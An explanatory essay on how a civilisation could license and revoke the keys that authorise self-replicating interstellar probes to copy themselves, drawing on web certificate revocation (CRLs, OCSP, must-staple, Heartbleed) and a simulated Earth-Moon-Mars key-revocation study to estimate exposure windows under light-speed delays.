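# Revoking Compromised Replication Keys When Messages Take Centuries to Arrive

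## Replication licences and what a stolen key allows

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself out of the rock, metal and gas it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one. Many writers call such craft von Neumann probes because the theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on self-reproducing machines appeared in 1966. Their appeal is that a civilization could launch one probe, which would make several more, and in time the descendants would reach far more stars than the civilization had the resources to visit itself.

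People worry that self-replicating probes could multiply out of control. One way to limit this is to let a probe copy itself only when it holds a replication licence, a message that the launching civilization (the origin) has signed with a secret key. The licence ties every copy to a decision by the origin, but anyone who steals the key can license copies at will. A notice cancelling the key travels no faster than light, so a probe 500 light-years away receives it at least 500 years after it is sent.

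### A probe that builds its own factory

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) worked out the design that later writers return to. He started from Project Daedalus, a British study of an uncrewed flight past Barnard's star, and roughly doubled its payload so that the craft could stop and reproduce. His probe, REPRO, has a mass of about 10 million tonnes with its fuel. It accelerates for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about four more. It then enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and drops a 443-tonne package of robots and machinery called SEED.

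SEED spends its first 500 years digging ore and making more of its own machinery, growing by about 1.3% a year from 443 tonnes to a factory of some 346,000 tonnes. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new REPRO, while balloon-borne plants extract fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere, so the first copy leaves about 1,000 years after the landing. Growing first is much faster, because the original 443 tonnes of machinery would need 390,000 years to build a probe directly. Freitas thought that with good maintenance a factory might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes, one every 500 years.

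He also noticed that a seed left to grow for 1,000 years instead of 500 could turn out three probes every two years. A licence that governed only the launch of finished probes would not stop the factory from growing in the meantime.

Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Ottawa, assumes much faster copying. According to *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), an article on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, he allows at most a few years for each stop and a cruising speed of a tenth of light speed, so travel takes up nearly all the time.

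Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, grants that physics does not forbid a self-replicating probe but doubts that anyone could build one, since it would have to concentrate ore without gravity or water, make its own furnace linings, produce semiconductors and survive thousands of years of ageing on the way. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, judge small probes feasible if they carry their microchips from home, but such a probe stops copying itself when the chips run out. Licences matter for a more capable probe that can make everything it needs.

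### Why anyone would want a limit

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman described the most extreme form of this fear in 1983. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts their argument that a single probe whose descendants kept multiplying exponentially could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years, and that any species clever enough to build one would see the danger and refrain. Ellery thinks the machines are too useful for anyone to refrain. He is also not sure that runaway copying is realistic, because available resources limit it. Still, he told Universe Today in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* that people ask him about it more than anything else, and that engineers ought to have an answer.

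Replicating probes may also use material that belongs to others. Freitas expected that humanity would regard an alien probe copying itself on one of Jupiter's moons as a kind of technological cancer and would try to destroy it. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, holds that makers must take responsibility for what their probes do, which is hard to reconcile with launching probes that nobody can stop.

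*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) proposes a cap on replication modelled on human cells, which lose a little of their chromosome ends at each division and stop dividing after about 50 rounds. Ellery's probe stores its building instructions in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells. Before each round of copying, the parent physically removes one cell from the tail, and the offspring inherit the shortened tail. With two offspring per machine per generation, the population triples each time, so a tail of 13 cells allows about 1.6 million machines. For 24 generations Ellery gives 424 billion, the sum over all generations, but his printed formula gives 282 billion, the figure for the last generation alone.

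The cap works without messages from home and contains no secret. Ellery acknowledges that its weak point is the extra counter that limits each machine to two offspring, because copying would continue without limit if the counter stuck. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus on board to disable the machine's control circuits when it begins a third copy. Even if the counter works perfectly, the makers set the limit at launch and cannot change it in response to what they learn later.

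In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) suggested that Earth could control machines on the Moon by withholding sodium and chlorine, which the machines cannot easily find there. Ellery accepts that this kind of control does not suit an interstellar probe, which has no supply line to cut. A reader commenting on the Centauri Dreams article suggested making replication depend on a signal from the people who sent the probe, but did not say how the probe would tell a genuine signal from a forged one.

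### How a signed licence works

Public-key signatures solve that problem. The origin generates two numbers together, a signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can show to anyone. It uses the signing key to attach signatures to messages. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not make one.

The scheme that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how this is possible. It uses a set of points that one can add together, with an agreed starting point G, and all the arithmetic on ordinary numbers wraps around at a large prime q. The signing key is a random number x, and the public key is the point X = xG, which means G added to itself x times. Computing X from x is quick. Nobody knows a practical way to get back from X to x on an ordinary computer. To sign a message m, the origin

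- picks a fresh random number k and computes R = kG;
- computes e = H(R, X, m), where H is a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a number of fixed size;
- computes s = k + ex and sends the pair (R, s) along with the message.

The probe's licence verifier recomputes e and accepts the message if sG = R + eX. For a genuine signature the equation always holds, because (k + ex)G = kG + e(xG). Altering one character of the message changes e, and the equation fails. The verifier needs only X, so a thief who captures a probe and reads out its memory finds nothing that helps forge a licence.

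A careful origin would write into each licence the name of the probe that may copy itself, the number of copies allowed, a serial number, a not-before date and an expiry date. The time between the two dates is the validity window. The dates need a common calendar, and the natural choice is the origin date, which is the date in the rest frame of the Solar System's centre of mass.

Earth cannot sign every licence itself. A probe 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for the answer to a request. The origin therefore lends out its authority. A colony makes its own key pair, and the origin signs a certificate, a statement that this public key belongs to this colony and that verifiers may accept its licences until a given date. Every probe leaves home with the origin's public key on board and can follow the chain from there. On receiving a licence, the verifier has to

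1. check the signature on the colony's certificate with the origin's public key;
2. check that today's date falls within the certificate's dates;
3. check that it has received no revocation of the certificate, that is, no signed notice withdrawing trust before the expiry date;
4. check the signature on the licence with the colony's public key;
5. check that the licence names this probe, that its dates cover today and that the probe has not used it before.

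Expiry works without any further message, as long as the verifier knows the date. Revocation can take effect sooner if the notice arrives, but it often fails even on Earth, where messages cross the network in a fraction of a second.

### Stealing a licence, a colony's key or the origin's key

A single stolen licence does little harm if the origin issued it for one named probe and one copy. The thief cannot alter it without invalidating the signature, and can at worst deliver it to the probe that would have received it anyway. A licence that names no probe works on every verifier it reaches, and a thief can rebroadcast it in all directions until it expires. Self-copying also complicates naming, because an exact copy inherits its parent's name. If the parent marks the licence as spent only after copying its memory, both parent and offspring will hold an unspent licence. The parent therefore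 has to mark the licence as spent before copying its memory, and give the offspring a new name before switching it on.

A thief with a colony's signing key can write new licences and choose the probes, the number of copies and the dates, within the limits set by the colony's certificate. Verifiers reject the colony's licences once the certificate has expired, and the origin can add other restrictions, such as making the key valid only for probes in one region or barring it from certifying further keys. A limit on the total number of copies is harder to enforce, because each probe sees only the licences that reach it and cannot count the rest. A colonial government that stops answering to Earth can misuse the key in the same way without stealing it. In either case, the origin keeps its own key, so it can sign a revocation notice or decline to renew the certificate.

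The origin's own key is the worst one to lose. Whoever holds it can license any probe anywhere, certify keys of their own making and revoke the certificates of honest colonies, which would stop legitimate copying as well. A verifier cannot tell the thief from the origin, because its only test is the equation above, which both can satisfy. The origin can still broadcast a warning, but the thief can sign a denial. A thief might also obtain this key without a break-in. If the origin ever signs two licences with the same k, anyone who has both can solve for x with school algebra. A large enough quantum computer could also calculate x from the public key, a possibility worth taking seriously over several centuries.

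All this assumes that the verifier is intact and that the probe obeys it. A thief who captures a probe and knows how to rebuild it can remove the verifier and then needs no key. Copying errors might also remove it. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that errors must build up over the generations in any self-replicating system whose parts have finite accuracy. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) offers a reason to worry less about such errors, pointing out that engineers would design these machines with care, whereas evolution has no foresight.

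Freitas gave his probe six copies of its instructions, with a third copy breaking the tie when two disagree. He estimated that at the mutation rate of living things, about one in a million, significant evolution would take a billion years. That estimate concerns improvement, but a single fault is enough to break a licence verifier. At one such fault per million copies, Ellery's 1.6 million machines would probably include one or two that copy without a licence, and their descendants would outnumber the machines that still require one. Error correction can make the rate far lower, and the example that follows assumes a rate of zero.

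### The running example

Suppose the origin is at Earth and has certified colonies at distances of 4.2 light-years (the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star), 100 light-years and 500 light-years. Each colony licenses the probes in its neighbourhood.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | distance from Earth to a colony in light-years, and so also the years a radio message takes | 4.2, 100 or 500 |
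| v | speed of a probe as a fraction of light speed | 0.1 |
| D | time the authority on Earth needs to notice a theft once evidence of it has arrived | 10 years |
| g | copying time, from the start of work on a copy to its completion | 5 or 500 years |
| L | length of a licence's validity window | the designer's choice |
| W | exposure window, the time during which a verifier still accepts what a thief signs | depends on the design |

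At this speed a probe takes 42, 1,000 and 5,000 years (d/v) to reach the three colonies. The two copying times represent Ellery's fast machines and Freitas's slow ones. The 500-year figure is the interval between launches from a finished factory, and a newly landed seed would need twice as long to make its first copy. The ten years for D is a guess, because nobody has experience detecting this kind of theft.

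The number of copies a thief can make during an exposure window depends on the copying time. If every machine makes one copy every g years and the raw material lasts, the number of machines grows by a factor of 2^(W/g) over a window of W years. With g = 5, a 100-year window allows 20 doublings, which turn one probe into about a million. With g = 500, the window closes before the first copy is complete. But if the verifier checks the licence only when work begins, the probe would carry on for the remaining 400 years and launch the copy, so a slow-copying probe should check again before launch.

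## How certificate revocation fails on Earth

A browser opening a secure web page makes nearly the same checks as a probe's licence verifier. The website sends a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to vouch for websites. A higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate. The chain ends at a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system, much as the origin's public key comes with the probe. The browser checks the signatures and dates, then must find out whether an authority has revoked any certificate in the chain.

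That last step matters when someone steals a website's secret key. The thief can pose as the website, or read what visitors send to it, until the certificate expires or browsers learn of the revocation. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) calls this a default-valid model, because a certificate counts as valid until someone revokes it. Engineers have tried several ways of delivering revocations to browsers, but none has worked well.

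### Revocation lists

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. Each authority publishes a signed file listing the serial number of every certificate it has revoked, the time it was revoked and sometimes the reason. The certificate carries the web address of the list, and the browser downloads the list and looks for the serial number. Lists go out of date, and according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2021), industry rules require authorities to issue a new one at least every seven days.

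The trouble with revocation lists is their size. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 lists every day for six months and found that each entry takes about 38 bytes. Half the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, one of Apple's, had over 2.6 million entries and took up 76 megabytes. A browser had to download the whole list to check one certificate, and a saved copy was little help because 95% of the lists expired within a day. Authorities could split their lists, but even after GoDaddy split its own into 322, its certificates still pointed to lists averaging over a megabyte.

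### Asking about one certificate at a time

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard from 1999, replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to a responder, a server that the authority runs. The responder returns a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the dates between which it is valid. The exchange usually takes less than a kilobyte.

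It also reveals to the authority which website the visitor is opening, and from which internet address. The answer may also be out of date. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, points out that authorities prepare their answers in advance, and the ones he surveyed issued answers valid for about seven days. The rules allow up to ten days. A thief who saves a "good" answer just before the revocation can keep showing it to browsers until it expires, so the exposure window can last ten days after the revocation even when every part of the system works.

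The responders did not always work. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, sent 14,634 requests every hour to 536 responders from six locations around the world, from late April to early September 2018. No location got answers from every responder in any hour. More than a third of the responders had at least one outage, usually of a few hours, and two never answered. The paper gives the average failure rate as 1.7% in one sentence and as 2.2% to 5.7%, depending on the location, in another. These figures contradict each other, but either would mean a lot of failures for a check that a browser has to make on most pages.

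Some responders also set the wrong validity dates on their answers. Fifteen sent answers that were not yet valid when they arrived, and another 85 left no margin, so a browser with a slightly slow clock would have rejected them. One responder's answers were valid for 1,251 days, long enough to hide a revocation for more than three years.

### Why browsers go ahead without an answer

A browser that gets no answer to a revocation check can either refuse the page (fail-closed, or hard-fail among browser engineers) or load it as if the certificate were good (fail-open, or soft-fail). The certificate standard defines the status in this case as "undetermined" but doesn't specify what to do next.

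Browser makers mostly chose to load the page when a revocation check gets no answer, because people blame the browser if it refuses a page that another opens. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* adds that the networks in some hotels and aeroplanes block these checks, so a fail-closed browser would show needless warnings there. A certificate authority's responder would also become a single point of failure for every site the authority had certified.

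To test how widespread this was, Liu and colleagues created their own root certificate, installed it in each browser, and built 244 test websites whose certificates were revoked or whose status servers were unreachable in various ways. Across 30 combinations of browser and operating system, every browser except Internet Explorer silently accepted a website's certificate when its status was unavailable. Internet Explorer 11 refused the page, and version 10 showed a warning. Desktop Chrome checked only the costlier "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities examine the applicant more thoroughly. No mobile browser checked whether certificates were revoked, although those on Android requested the status information and then ignored it.

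Browsers fail open because servers are unreliable, but doing so defeats the purpose of the check. A stolen key is only useful to someone who can get between the visitor and the real website, for instance by controlling the wireless network in a café. That person can also block the browser's request to the responder, and when no answer comes, the browser accepts the stolen certificate. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes this argument to Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome at Google. Chrome switched off routine OCSP checks in 2012, and Ristić thinks this improved the browser, since the checks worked only when nobody was attacking.

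Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that browsers should fail closed, because customers would then press authorities to run better servers and ordinary web caches could keep copies of the answers available during an outage. The 2018 measurements give them some support, since Akamai, which runs such caches, recorded no failures in 60 hours of requests from two sites to about 20 responders. But on 25 April 2018 the responders of a single authority, Comodo, went down for two hours, and the certificate status of about 163,000 of the million most popular websites was unavailable from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Fail-closed browsers there could not have opened any of those sites without saved answers.

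### Making the website bring the answer

With OCSP stapling, the web server periodically fetches a signed OCSP response about its own certificate and sends it along with the certificate. The browser doesn't need to contact anyone else, which removes the delay and the loss of privacy. But stapling alone doesn't stop someone who has stolen the certificate's private key, because they can leave out the response and rely on the browser to accept the certificate without it.

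In 2015 engineers closed that gap with must-staple, a mark inside the certificate that tells the browser to refuse the connection unless the website sends a fresh answer with the certificate. The thief cannot remove the mark without invalidating the authority's signature, and cannot get a new "good" answer once the authority has revoked the certificate, so blocking the network no longer helps. In effect, the answer becomes a licence that lasts about a week and that the website has to keep renewing.

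In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found must-staple on only about 30,000 of 113 million valid certificates, nearly all of them from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, and its iPhone version did not. The two popular web servers the team tested, Apache and Nginx, did not fetch a revocation status before the first visitor needed one. A website that turned on must-staple therefore risked locking out Firefox visitors and gained no protection for visitors using other browsers.

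### Lists that browser makers send out

Browser makers can also collect revocations and send them to every browser in advance. Once the list arrives, the browser can recognize a revoked certificate even if a thief on a café network blocks its live revocation check. To prevent this, the thief would have to block the browser's updates from the moment of revocation onwards.

Liu and colleagues found that Chrome's CRLSet, a list of the revocations Google considered most important, contained 0.35% of all revocations.

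CRLite, which Mozilla uses in Firefox, tries to include every revoked certificate by compressing the list with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. For each revoked certificate, a few hash functions turn its identifier into positions in the row, and the builder sets the bits there to one. To look up a certificate, the browser computes its positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is zero, the certificate is not on the list. If they are all one, the certificate is either revoked or a false positive, meaning that other certificates happened to set the same bits. CRLite corrects false positives with a second filter that contains every valid certificate the first one wrongly flags, a third that contains every revoked certificate the second one wrongly flags, and so on until no mistakes are left.

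A reply in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP* cites a 2020 figure of 152 million certificates in 1.3 megabytes, or about a fifteenth of a bit per certificate. But the method needs a complete list of valid certificates, which the web has only because authorities enter new certificates in public logs. It may also be wrong about certificates issued after the list was compiled, including any that a thief has since signed with an authority's key. The remedy in that case is to revoke the authority's own certificate.

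### Heartbleed

All these methods depend on somebody requesting the revocation. The Heartbleed bug, which became public on 7 April 2014, showed how often nobody does. The bug was in OpenSSL, a program library that many web servers use for encryption. An attacker could send a one-byte message labelled as 64 kilobytes long, and the server would send back 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in memory, which might include the website's secret key. The attack left no trace in the server's logs, so every affected website had to assume that someone had its key, repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

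Zhang and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet to see who did. They looked at certificates for the million most popular domains and used the optional features each server supported to work out which servers had run the faulty software, including those since repaired. This test identified 98.1% of the servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable at the time.

Researchers counted 107,712 certificates exposed by the Heartbleed bug. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. They had repaired their software much faster, and only about a tenth of the affected sites were still running the faulty version. Of the certificates that owners replaced because of Heartbleed, 60% stayed unrevoked, so anyone who had stolen the old key could keep using it. In 4.1% of the replacements, the owner put the same key into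 the new certificate, which gave no protection if that key had been stolen. In *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* (2014), Netcraft counted over 30,000 certificates across the wider web whose owners had revoked the old certificate but reused its key.

The share of exposed certificates still unrevoked after x days followed the curve 0.179e^(−0.073x) + 0.830. Under this formula, half of the owners who would ever revoke did so within about nine and a half days, and 83% of the certificates would never be revoked. Three weeks of data cannot show that a certificate will never be revoked, but Liu and colleagues, whose scans ran to March 2015, also found that owners soon returned to their old habits while many exposed certificates remained.

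About 95% of authorities had signed a new revocation list within the past day, so they could have added a certificate almost at once. Revocations also dropped every weekend, which suggests that people caused the delay. Dumitraș (2014), who worked on the study, thought that many administrators did not understand why replacing a certificate was not enough. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a fifth of the replaced but unrevoked certificates would stay valid for at least two more years, and a few until 2020.

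### The end of OCSP

In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on the rules for certificates, voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Microsoft, the last browser maker to require OCSP, dropped the requirement in October 2024. Let's Encrypt stopped putting responder addresses in new certificates on 7 May 2025 and turned off its responders on 6 August, after all its 90-day certificates with those addresses had expired. Website owners who used must-staple had to change their settings before May, when Let's Encrypt began refusing all requests for must-staple certificates.

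In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Let's Encrypt's director, Aas (2025), gave privacy as the main reason for ending the service. Let's Encrypt did not record who visited which site, but it might have done so by accident or under a court order. He also cited the work of running the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in early 2025. A network of caches answered most of them, but some 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

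Some people who had set up must-staple were angry. The operator who started the forum thread had taken the time to get stapling right and saw no reason to undo it because others had got it wrong. He also objected that certificates protect e-mail and other services as well as web pages, and that it made no sense for every such program to manage its own revocation lists. He had a point about privacy, because stapling reveals nothing about visitors to the authority. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024) cites other problems with must-staple, namely the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from faulty web servers. People who replied to the operator made much the same argument, and one put the share of users on browsers that did not properly check OCSP at around 70%.

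As of 2026, revocation status mostly reaches browsers in two steps. Each authority publishes its revocation list as an ordinary file, then browser makers collect and process the lists from all authorities and send the result to their users. This arrangement copes better with outages. When Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates in May 2026, mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026) could reassure website owners that their existing certificates would keep working, because browsers didn't need to reach Let's Encrypt to open a page.

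Scott Helme, a security researcher who welcomed the end of OCSP, doubts that CRLite suits anything much smaller than a desktop computer or a powerful phone. Ristić expected the new lists to cover at least the certificates of intermediate authorities, which sit between the roots and the websites, but was unsure whether the lists could handle every revocation after an event like Heartbleed. Both think the longer-term answer is certificates that last only a few days and hardly need revoking.

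### Where the time goes

The exposure window on the web adds up from several delays. Let D be the time it takes to notice the theft, as in the running example. Let A be the time the revoker then takes to act, F the time until the notice reaches the browser, and E the time from the theft until the certificate expires. Then

W = min(D + A + F, E).

Detection can take years. Heartbleed entered OpenSSL in March 2012, and Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014. After intruders broke into the certificate authorities Comodo and DigiNotar in 2011, Google introduced public logs that help browser makers spot certificates that authorities should never have issued. *F-PKI* (Chuat, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2021) points out that the logs reveal such a certificate only after it has been issued. They also don't reveal when a thief has copied an honest website's key.

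Revocation can fail because the revoker is slow or chooses not to revoke. Most owners of certificates exposed by Heartbleed were slow to revoke them. In March 2020, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than three million certificates because of a fault in its own checks, but it ultimately revoked 1.7 million.

The notice may also be impossible to fetch. Besides the responder outages, Liu and colleagues found 4,384 website certificates and 18 certificates of intermediate authorities that listed no address for revocation information, so browsers had no way to detect their revocation. Notices also disappear, because authorities have to keep them only until the certificate expires. Korzhitskii and Carlsson watched 589 certificates change from "revoked" to "good" after that date. This is harmless if the browser's clock is correct. A browser whose clock ran far enough behind would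 treat the expired certificate as current, check its status, and receive a signed response that it was good.

If the browser fails open and the thief can block the notice, F has no limit and the window lasts until expiry, so W = E. Detecting the theft or revoking the certificate sooner then makes no difference. The reasons for failing open are much weaker for a probe, though, because a probe that refuses to copy itself loses only time, while a browser that refuses to load a page loses users to rivals.

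No higher authority can sign a revocation notice for a stolen root key. Liu and colleagues note that the only way to revoke a root certificate is to delete it from every device that trusts it. Chuat and colleagues explain that this disables every legitimate website that depends on the authority, along with the fraudulent ones. Browser makers can still delete the certificate, because they send out software updates signed with their own keys, which a thief with an authority's root key does not have. A probe that trusts only the origin's key has no such outside party to remove that key if it is stolen.

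## Revocation when the warning travels at the speed of light

On the web, people cause most of the delay between a key's theft and its effective revocation, but between stars the notice itself takes years to arrive. The thief's forged licences travel no faster than the warning, so the delay that matters is the warning's lag behind them.

### The length of the exposure window

Suppose that in year 0 a thief at a place A steals a signing key and immediately broadcasts forged licences. An authority at R can revoke the key, and a probe at V will accept the forgeries until it hears of the revocation. Let AR stand for the number of years light takes to travel between A and R, and likewise for RV and AV. Then

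- the first forged licence reaches the probe in year AV;
- evidence of the theft reaches the authority in year AR;
- the authority notices the theft and signs a revocation in year AR + D;
- the revocation reaches the probe in year AR + D + RV.

The probe accepts forgeries from year AV until the revocation arrives, so the exposure window is

W = AR + D + RV − AV.

A message that goes from A to V by way of R can't arrive sooner than one that goes directly, so W is never shorter than D. Any difference between them is the delay added by sending the news through the authority.

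If the theft happens at the origin, the thief and the authority are in the same place, so AR is zero, RV equals AV, and W = D. D is ten years in the running example, so the window lasts ten years at every distance. A probe near Proxima Centauri accepts forgeries from year 4.2 to year 14.2, and a probe 500 light-years away accepts them from year 500 to year 510.

A theft at the colony 100 light-years away is much worse for the probes near the thief. Forged licences reach them at once, but the evidence takes 100 years to reach Earth, the authority takes ten years to notice it, and the revocation takes another 100 years to come back. These probes are exposed for 210 years. The same kind of theft would expose nearby probes for 18.4 years at the Proxima colony and 1,010 years at the colony 500 light-years away.

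The same thief is hardly more dangerous to probes near Earth than a thief on Earth would be. The forgeries and the evidence both take 100 years to get there, which leaves a window of ten years. For probes 100 light-years from Earth at right angles to the colony's direction, the window is about 69 years. Limiting the colony's certificate to its own region would protect these distant probes, but the probes within that region would still be at risk, and they have the longest window.

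All these figures assume that evidence of the theft starts travelling in year 0, but a thief may leave no trace, as was possible with Heartbleed. If the first evidence is an unlicensed copy at V, the authority learns of it in year AV + RV, and the window becomes 2RV + D wherever the thief is. A theft on Earth that nobody there notices exposes probes 100 light-years away for 210 years instead of ten.

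### Catching a probe in flight

A thief might also put a forged licence aboard a new probe and launch it. Suppose the probe leaves Earth in year 0 at speed v, and Earth broadcasts the revocation in year D. In year t the probe has covered a distance vt and the signal c(t − D), where c is the speed of light. The signal catches up when the two are equal, which happens in year

t = D / (1 − v/c).

If Earth sends the revocation ten years after launch, it reaches a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed about 11 years after launch, when the probe is 1.1 light-years from Earth and has not reached any star. A probe at half light speed receives it 20 years after launch. At 99% of light speed, the probe receives it 1,000 years after launch, when the probe is 990 light-years away.

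A revocation overtakes a probe travelling at speed v to a star d light-years from Earth if D, the delay before the authority sends it, is less than d(c/v − 1) years. At a tenth of light speed, the authority has about 38 years to notice the theft and respond if the probe is bound for Proxima, and 900 years if its destination is 100 light-years away. At 99% of light speed, it has about one year for the more distant star. When probes are slow, a key stolen on Earth is mainly a danger to machines already at other stars, because a thief can reach those by radio.

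A launch from a colony is harder to stop. If the thief launches a probe from the colony at 100 light-years, heading away from Earth, the revocation does not reach the colony until year 210. It overtakes the probe in year 233, about 23 light-years beyond the colony, so the probe can reach any star on its path before that point.

The probe must also have its receiver on and tuned to a lower frequency than the one Earth used. A signal from behind arrives with its waves stretched, to about 11% longer if the probe is travelling at a tenth of light speed and 14 times as long at 99%.

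### Copies made during the window

The table applies the doubling formula, 2^(W/g), to these windows. It starts from one machine and counts only finished copies.

| Theft at | Probes at risk | W in years | Machines if g = 5 | Machines if g = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | at any distance | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Colony at 4.2 light-years | beside the thief | 18.4 | 8 | 1 |
| Colony at 100 light-years | beside the thief | 210 | 4.4 trillion | 1 |
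| Colony at 500 light-years | beside the thief | 1,010 | 6 × 10^60 | 4 |
| Any of the colonies | near Earth | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The population of a machine that copies itself in five years can double 42 times in a 210-year window, but a machine that needs 500 years cannot finish a single copy. If the theft happens 500 light-years away, the slower machine has time for two doublings.

The largest figure in the table is impossible, because the Sun contains only about 10^57 atoms. Even 4.4 trillion machines may be too many. If each had the mass of Freitas's fuelled probe, about ten million tonnes, building them would take about 18 times the mass of our asteroid belt. Machines of 443 tonnes, the mass of his landing package, would together weigh only about 0.2% as much as the dwarf planet Ceres. A scarce element or the energy supply would more likely limit their number.

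Once a planetary system runs short of resources, the next generation has to travel to other stars. At a tenth of light speed, nothing the thief launches can get further than 21 light-years in 210 years. That region contains roughly 150 stars if they are as common there as near the Sun. The doubling formula therefore gives an upper limit, and it is a fair guide only for the first few dozen years.

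### A simulated theft between Earth, the Moon and Mars

Engineers already face a small version of this problem in the Solar System, and they disagree about how hard it is. The survey *Cryptographic Key Management in Delay Tolerant Networks* (Menesidou, Katos and Kambourakis, 2017) called key revocation impractical in networks with long delays. *Orbital Trust and Privacy* (Koisser, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) concluded that nobody had solved it for space without impractical demands on memory or bandwidth. A team at Oxford thinks the web's methods will do, and tested them in a simulated network in *KeySpace* (Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025).

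The network has 66 satellites and 256 ground stations at Earth, 66 satellites and 12 ground stations at Mars, and 8 satellites and 12 ground stations at the Moon. Three large ground stations on Earth communicate with one relay satellite at the Moon and one at Mars. The relays pass behind the Moon or Mars on every orbit, which cuts the link, so the team ran the simulation from four starting times to cover every combination of open and closed links.

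The attacker in the simulation has stolen an ordinary user's private key and controls at least one machine in the network. The attacker wants to reach as many other machines as possible, for as long as possible, and may jam radio links to delay the revocation. The authorities' keys are safe. For the probes, this is closer to the theft of a colony's key than of the origin's.

Smailes and colleagues measure success by the coverage time, which is how long after an authority issues a revocation the attacker can still send messages that a given group of victims will accept. Ignoring the short hop between a victim and its nearest authority, the coverage time is RV − AV, the time the revocation takes to reach the victims minus the time the attacker's messages take. It can be negative. If the attacker is on Mars, 20 light-minutes away, and Earth revokes the key, receivers on Earth reject even messages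 sent up to 20 minutes before the revocation, because those arrive after it. Receivers on Mars keep accepting the attacker's messages for 20 minutes after the revocation is issued.

The coverage time leaves out how long the authority takes to learn of the theft. Adding this time gives the exposure window, W = AR + D + coverage time. For the colony at 100 light-years, the coverage time is +100 years for probes beside the thief and −100 years for probes at Earth. Adding the 110 years of AR + D gives exposure windows of 210 and 10 years, as before.

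In the simplest arrangement, every receiver has to ask a single authority on Earth about every new certificate. With OCSP, this added an average of 116 seconds to the start of a conversation. When the team gave each part of the network its own authority, able to answer for any certificate, the delay fell to about 5 seconds. With revocation lists, it fell from 118 seconds to 24. The team writes that a central authority also makes the network drop a large number of messages, but in its results for the Earth, Moon and Mars network, every message arrived in all four centralised set-ups, so the case against a central authority there rests on the delay.

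With local authorities and no jamming, the average coverage time was −104.5 seconds for both revocation lists and ordinary OCSP. The worst case was 1,439 seconds, or 24 minutes, mostly because of the time light takes to travel between planets.

Stapling did much worse, averaging 1,366 seconds. The sender of a stapled message gets proof that its key is still valid from its own local authority, so a thief can keep collecting fresh proofs until the revocation reaches the thief's end of the network. If the thief were at the colony 100 light-years away, the window would be 210 years for every probe in range, including those at Earth, unless they also checked the thief's key against their own list.

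The team then jammed chosen links so that they lost either 10% or 50% of their messages. Jamming the links around the authorities changed the average by five seconds at most. Jamming the relay links at 50% raised the average for lists and ordinary OCSP to 2,670 seconds and the worst case to 6,460 seconds, nearly an hour and 50 minutes.

Jamming in the simulation can only delay a revocation, because the network resends every lost message until the receiver confirms it. A confirmation from 100 light-years away would arrive 200 years after Earth sent the original message, and until then Earth would have to keep resending the revocation without knowing whether anyone had received it. A jammer as far from the probe as Earth is from the Sun, using the same kind of antenna, could match the signal of a transmitter 100 light-years away with one forty-trillionth of its power. A receiving dish aimed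 narrowly at Earth would shut out much of the interference, unless the jammer were in its line of sight.

The team proposes using the relays as a firewall. Once a relay learns that an authority has revoked a key, it drops every message signed with that key. The relay also checks certificates as messages pass through, so the receiver doesn't need a separate exchange with an authority. In OCSP Parallel, the version the team recommends, messages that stay on one planet travel directly while a small signed query goes through the local authority.

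When half the messages on the relay links were lost, the filter reduced the average coverage time to about 690 seconds, compared with 2,670 for ordinary OCSP, and cut the worst case to about an hour. Without jamming, it was not much better than ordinary OCSP, at −106.4 seconds compared with −104.5. The filter is useful when messages are queued at the relay, because it can remove a thief's message that is already waiting there.

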